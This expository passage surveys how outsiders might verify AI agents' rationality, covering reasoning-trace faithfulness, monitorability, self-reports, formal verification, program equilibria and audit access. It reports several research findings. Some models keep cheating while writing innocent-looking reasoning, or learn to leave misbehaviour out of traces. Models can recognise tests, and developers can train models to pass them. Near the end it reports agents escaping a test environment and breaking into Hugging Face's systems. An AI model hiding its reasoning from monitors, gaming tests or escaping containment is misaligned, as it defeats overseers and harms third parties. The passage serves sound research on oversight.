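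The hint test may overstate unfaithfulness a little. Adding almost any text to a prompt can change a model's answer, so some answers may have moved to the hinted option by chance. In those cases, a trace that left out the hint would be accurate. The test also covers only influences that the researcher planted. A model that readily mentions a professor's hint may still be unable to report a tendency it acquired in training, such as avoiding risk.

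Researchers can also intervene on the reasoning trace, much as Gilg and colleagues did on activations. Young describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others. To test a trace that calculates expected utilities, researchers could change a probability partway through from 0.2 to 0.8. If the altered total favours another option but the agent's choice stays the same, the written calculation did not determine the choice.

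A model's written reasoning can be bad even when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined school mathematics problems whose steps a program can check. The models often gave invalid derivations for correct answers, especially on harder problems, even though nobody had given them a reason to hide their reasoning.

### Can a monitor use the trace?

For many purposes, a reasoning trace's *monitorability*, meaning whether someone reading it can catch bad behaviour, matters more than its faithfulness. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as on the model that wrote the trace. Li and colleagues count a behaviour as monitorable only if a monitor detects it more accurately on new cases than a simple baseline would.

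A study of security flaws shows how a monitor can fail even with plenty of information. A jury of three OpenAI models saw the software, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the smallest of the three models whose analyses it graded, the jury was right 42 per cent of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53 per cent of the time. Across all three graded models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, it unanimously accepted a claim about a memory error that both human reviewers rejected as technically impossible.

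The traces may have been faithful despite this failure. When Li and colleagues removed the direction linked to identifying a vulnerability from the model's activations, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is weak evidence that the stated step was somewhat connected to the verdict, but the jury still could not tell good analyses from bad ones.

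In a second study, by contrast, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint from an authority had changed. But a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the traces were faithful, or even that they helped the monitor. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model for the hint's effect failed, but there may still be a mechanism that is spread across the network.

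Larger evaluations are more encouraging. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites work by Guan and colleagues that found most current frontier models to be fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. It also cites experiments in which models struggled to evade monitors on tasks they could not do without writing out their reasoning. A trace is probably most useful on such tasks.

Training can reduce or increase monitorability. When developers penalise bad intentions in the trace, a model may keep cheating but write innocent-looking reasoning. Models trained only on documents describing a monitor have also learned to leave misbehaviour out of their traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), however, describes a method that restored much of the monitorability of models that had lost it, and improved predictions of safety-related behaviour in ordinary models on three benchmarks. A good monitorability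 result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

### Asking the agent, and asking people

A tester can ask the agent directly what matters to it instead of relying on a trace, but again needs to know the right answer to check the reply. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues chose the right answers themselves. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions about flats, loans, holidays and many other things using randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

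Suppose natural light has a weight of 60 and quiet has a weight of 20. A flat that is one point better for light and two points worse for quiet gains 60 and loses 40, so the model should learn to choose it. The researchers then asked the model how heavily it weighs light and quiet. Because the weights were random, the model could not answer by repeating what people usually say about flats.

The models' reports matched the weights they had learned far better than chance, though not perfectly. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on examples of accurate reports, which improved their reports about other decisions, including ones the researchers had not trained them to make in a particular way.

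This result is promising for anyone who wants to know an agent's utility function, since weights like these are part of one. But it does not show that the models observe their own calculations. A model might consider what it would choose in a few cases and infer the weights from those choices, as an outsider would. Its report could then be accurate for ordinary choices but wrong about what drives an unusual one. The models also had no reason to mislead anyone, which a tester could not assume about a deployed agent.

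The models in Plunkett's study described fairly accurately the weights that affected every decision in a category, while models in hint tests often failed to mention a hint that affected a single answer. This may be because a model has many chances to learn about its stable tendencies but none to learn about a one-off influence. The tasks differ in so many other ways that this explanation is only a guess.

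People are a low standard for comparison, because they can misreport the reasons for their own choices. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40 per cent of people chose the pair on the far right, and only 12 per cent chose the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it could have had any effect.

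People will even explain choices they did not make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to give the person the other one. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many who missed a swap justified their choice by describing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

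The stocking experiment is in effect a hint test on people, with position as the hint. People did worse on it than any model in Young's table, but the comparison is unfair to them because most of Young's hints were sentences in the prompt, which a model can easily quote, while the shoppers had nothing to quote. Young's nearest equivalent was to reorder the options so that the target answer always came first. This changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the main comparison because it added no text that could be acknowledged in a trace.

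## What would let an outsider verify an agent's rationality?

Researchers mostly judge an agent by what it does because, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe, behaviour is easier to assess than reasoning. Someone who also has the agent's code can try to prove mathematically that the agent is rational, which would cover every situation it might meet instead of a sample. How much anyone can prove depends mainly on the agent's design.

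### Why no program can check every agent

No program can check the code of every possible agent and always report correctly whether the agent would ever accept a money pump. For any such checker, a programmer can write an agent that runs a copy of the checker on the agent's own code. If the checker answers "never", the agent accepts the next money pump it meets, and if the checker answers "sometimes", the agent refuses every money pump. Either answer is wrong, so the checker can avoid a mistake about this agent only by never answering.

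*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses a similar construction to argue that no program can decide, for every model, whether its outputs always fit a given set of values. It reduces the problem to deciding, for every program, whether it will ever finish running, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. He proved that if some programs have a property of what programs do and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description. For example, a checker can easily tell whether a program has at most 100 states. But avoiding sure losses is a property of what an agent does, so the theorem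 applies to it.

It does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" but is right whenever it answers "yes" or "no", and such a checker can still be useful. A designer can also prove something about one particular program. Suppose an agent keeps a fixed table of utilities, always picks the option with the highest number and settles ties alphabetically. Its choices between pairs can never form a cycle, however long the table is, because they all follow a single ranking.

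*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is sceptical about verifying alignment in general, but accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of states. A checker could in principle go through them all, but every extra bit of memory doubles their number. For real agents, the number of states is usually a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem.

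### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

Designers can make proofs about an agent easier by giving it a structure that people can read. A *belief-desire-intention* agent separately stores its beliefs, goals and the plans it has committed to, along with rules for choosing a plan. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues have spent many years developing ways to verify such agents with a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible course of events in a system.

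The model checker runs the agent's actual program. Whenever the agent reads its sensors, the checker tries each combination of signals the tester allows, following what the agent does next before going back to try another. If a stated property fails, the checker reports the sequence of events that led to the failure. With six yes-or-no signals, there are 64 combinations at each step and 262,144 sequences after three steps. The checker skips states it has already explored, but the tester still has to keep the list of signals short.

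In 2017 Maryam Kamali, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used this method on software for vehicles that drive in a close convoy. They proved, among other properties, that a vehicle never starts to join the convoy unless it believes the leader has agreed. The proof covers every sequence of signals in the model and ties the manoeuvre to a particular belief, whereas a road test could show only that a vehicle waited on the occasions tested.

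The proof does not show that the belief is true. If a faulty radio turns the leader's refusal into an agreement, the vehicle will pull in and the theorem will still hold. Fisher, Dennis and Matt Webster accepted this limit in 2013, when they aimed to prove that an agent chooses properly given what it believes and left the accuracy of its sensors and the effects of its actions to other methods. The model can also omit something that matters, such as a signal nobody thought to include.

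Expected utility theory also judges a choice by the agent's own credences, so this kind of verification comes close to a proof of rationality. In practice, though, researchers prove that an agent follows particular rules, not that it maximises anything. Most of today's leading AI agents also lack the structure it requires. A developer could use a small verified program to control which actions a language model may take, but the proof would cover only that program and not the model's reasons for proposing an action.

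### What follows if every agent is rational?

Michael Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez and colleagues study a related problem called *rational verification*. Given the goals of each agent in a system, they ask what will happen if all the agents pursue them rationally.

Suppose two delivery robots wait at opposite ends of a narrow bridge, and each wants only to get across eventually. At each turn, each robot can enter or wait. A robot that enters alone gets across, but if both enter, both have to back out. An ordinary model checker would report that they might never cross, because both could enter at every turn.

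That outcome is not a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Whatever the other robot's program does, a robot could cross by entering on a turn when the other waits, or by waiting once while the other crosses and then following. Both robots therefore cross in every equilibrium, and a rational verifier would report that the system works.

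The result depends on the assumption that the robots are rational, so it can't be evidence that they are. It shows what an outsider would gain by establishing their rationality in some other way. The verifier also needs to know what each agent wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal this. The calculation can also be extremely slow. In the standard version, where goals are statements about what happens over time, the worst-case running time grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the problem. That is about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. Wooldridge, Gutierrez and their colleagues have built working tools, but only for small systems.

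### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network has no list of beliefs to inspect, but it is a mathematical function, and a single pass through it always finishes. In a common design, each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the total or zero, whichever is larger. Once we know which neurons output zero, the rest of the calculation is simple arithmetic, and a verifier can work out the network's highest and lowest outputs. The difficulty is the number of different combinations of neurons that could output zero.

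In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons that could each be on or off, which allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Their verifier ruled out most of these patterns in large groups. For 42 of the networks, they proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never advises that the way is clear.

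Verifiers have since handled much larger networks. The largest in their annual competition in 2023 was an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, the numbers set by training. The problems usually concern small changes to an input, such as whether slightly altering an image could change its label. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify, and those in the competition had only about 70,000 parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

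For a small network that puts a value on gambles, a verifier might prove that increasing a prize never lowers the value, for every prize and probability within some range. That would be much stronger than the ladder tests that Ajayi and colleagues ran on language models, which sampled a few steps. Even with a faster verifier, proving the same thing about a language model would require a mathematical definition of which texts describe the same gamble with a larger prize, and nobody knows how to write one for ordinary language.

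### Agents that read each other's code

The outsider verifying an agent may be another agent. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it moves.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does, so rational players who move once without seeing any code both defect and get 1 each.

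Now suppose both players submit this program: cooperate if the other program is identical to mine, otherwise defect. The programs are identical, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*. It is fragile, because an extra space in one program, or the same rule written in another language, makes both defect.

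In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues used a search for proofs instead of a comparison of texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's.

Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this conditional. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that whenever the axioms can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, they can also prove the statement itself. So S has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate. The argument works even if two programmers wrote their FairBots differently.

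If the axioms are sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will too. But against a program that always cooperates, it gets 2 points when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against an unconditional cooperator, earning 3 points.

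Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 how badly intuition can fail in these games. Two copies of a seemingly friendly program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, both defect if they search for long enough. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with S now the statement that both defect. If the search is too short to find the proof, they both cooperate, so the outcome depends on the search limit, which looks like a technical detail. Critch, Dennis and Russell listed ten open problems and concluded that game theory is poorly prepared to predict even single games between programs like these.

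There must also be a way to verify that the code each program reads is the code that will run. For language models, comparing weights is not enough, because two copies with identical weights can behave differently if only one is prompted to be ruthless. The comparison must also cover prompts, settings and any surrounding software. With current verifiers, one model cannot prove anything like FairBot's theorem about another model's weights, so for now these results apply only to short programs written for the purpose.

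### What does each kind of access allow?

Nobody can yet prove that a language model is rational, so an outsider has to combine weaker evidence. The available evidence depends on the outsider's access.

| Access | What a tester can conclude | What a tester cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | That the answers violate a stated standard, or that some utility function or credences would account for them | Why the agent gave them, or how it will answer different questions |
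| Repeated runs of a fixed version | How much the answers vary, and roughly how often the agent fails on questions of the same kind | How the agent behaves when it does not suspect a test, or after an update |
| Reasoning traces | Which considerations the agent wrote down, and whether the written calculation is valid | That those considerations determined the choice |
| Weights and activations | Whether changing an internal signal changes the choice; for a small network, that a property holds over a range of inputs | That a signal means the same thing everywhere, or that no hidden failure remains |
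| Training record | What the developers rewarded, and whether the agent trained on the test questions | Which goals the training in fact produced |
| Full design, including code, weights, prompts and surrounding software | For a simple or purpose-built agent, that a rule holds for every input in the model | For a large network, that it is rational in general; for any agent, that its beliefs are true |

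The second row requires more cooperation than it appears to. A developer can change a model or its hidden instructions from one day to the next, so a tester who collects answers over a month needs assurance that neither has changed.

Auditors usually describe access with a different set of labels. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish *black-box* access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs, from *white-box* access, which means seeing weights and activations and being able to train the model further. *Grey-box* access covers limited internal information, and *outside-the-box* access covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and records of actions held by a company that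 deploys somebody else's model. That company may know much more about a failure than the regulator, who typically arrives afterwards with black-box access. Because the labels vary, an audit report is easier to interpret if it lists the materials the auditor had.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits can show that failures exist but are poor evidence that there are none. A model has too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor must guess which ones matter. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output and use the result to search for failures. A tester could look for contradictory purchases in the same way, instead of drawing budgets at random.

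White-box access can also strengthen a favourable result. In one of their examples, a model might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only try many conversations and look for differences in the answers. An auditor with access to the activations can check whether they contain any information about the user's politics. If they don't, the model cannot be responding to it. A tester could likewise check for information about how a gamble was framed. However, an auditor may fail to find such information because the method of looking for it was poor.

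*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. This access provides evidence about the system itself, not just its documentation, it works for any design, and an auditor can easily question an AI system repeatedly. These are good reasons to insist on it. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this is too strong because models can sometimes recognise a test and developers can prepare for one.

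### How much is deeper access worth?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared what an auditor gains from deeper access with what it gains from more data and computing power (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They trained small neural networks as auditors in three tasks, and varied what each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups on average. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors. The small benefit from internals makes sense because the quantity is a difference between two averages of the outputs.

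Another task was to detect a dishonest developer who reports the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Auditors who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction improved detection by an average of 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, but even with full access the average auditor was far from reliable.

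The remaining task was to detect lies by four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. These are averages on the same scale:

| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities, no hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Auditors did slightly better with a hundred transcripts and access to one hidden layer than with 3,000 transcripts and no access to any, and further layers added almost nothing. But these auditors had learned from models instructed to lie, and were tested on the same kind of lie. On other kinds, the average for auditors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one kind, a model under pressure gives a different answer from its normal one. Auditors of two models were close to guessing on these lies, and deeper access made them worse.

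Consistency measures such as the CCEI resemble the first task because they depend only on the agent's choices. An outsider who wants a better estimate of a model's consistency should therefore probably ask for more queries before asking for the weights. Deeper access matters more for checking whether the answers come from the model the developer claims to be testing, or whether something about the model is hidden. However, Goyal and colleagues did not measure rationality, and in two of their three tasks the audited models were tiny classifiers with five inputs.

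Their results give some support to Google's 2021 claim to the European Union that other methods would always be better than access to source code for verifying an AI system. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is at least plausible for a neural network's source code without its weights, since the code mostly describes how to do the arithmetic and the behaviour depends on the weights. The claim is wrong for a belief-desire-intention agent, because its rules for choosing are in the code.

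### The costs of openness

A developer who hands over a model's weights risks having them stolen. Thieves could remove the model's safeguards and use it for harm, and competitors could learn how the developer trained it. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because people can use a model's answers to train a rival or to work out how to bypass its safeguards.

Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce these risks. Auditors could run any analysis on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, although some combinations of results might let them reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, under the same confidentiality terms as its employees. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person.

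Developers can train a model to pass a published test. Budget tests are fairly hard to memorise because a tester can draw new prices every time, but a developer could still train a model to be consistent about apples and loaves without making it more consistent about anything else. An auditor can guard against this by keeping some of the subjects and formats secret until after the test, while still publishing the scoring method.

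Showing an agent's code to an auditor is also safer than showing it to everyone. If a shopping agent's code includes the most it will pay for a flight, a seller who reads the code will charge exactly that. Letting an opponent read its code helps FairBot, but doing so usually hurts a buyer in a negotiation. An auditor could confirm that the prices the agent will pay are consistent without revealing them.

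Trade secrets also affect what the public learns from an audit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish. Some redaction is reasonable, but if the developer decides what to redact, readers can't tell whether it removed a secret or an embarrassing result.

### What will outside auditors be able to see?

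Developers currently choose what auditors see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders are often limited to black-box queries and rarely get to examine a model's internals, training data or internal test results. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of such access, from black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update, to white-box access with comprehensive information.

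Outsiders' access remained limited even after a serious incident, in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. They could not query the main model involved, so for that model they lacked even the access in the first row of the table above.

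Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have said they would welcome outside evaluators working inside their companies. In response, a group of experts set conditions for such arrangements in a September 2026 letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The group wants full access, according to the headline of The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

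Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees everyone involved. The accord creates no new legal requirements.

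On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed on deadlines. They are to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

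The reported terms do not specify what the auditors will see. Access to weights, logs and training records would seem to satisfy the commitment, but so would access to only documents and interviews. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gaps are real. For example, a firm that helped design a company's controls could apparently later assess them.

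The auditors' task is also narrower than verifying rationality. They will assess whether a company's controls work, including those meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could do this well and publish a favourable report without testing whether the model's choices are consistent or what goals they serve.
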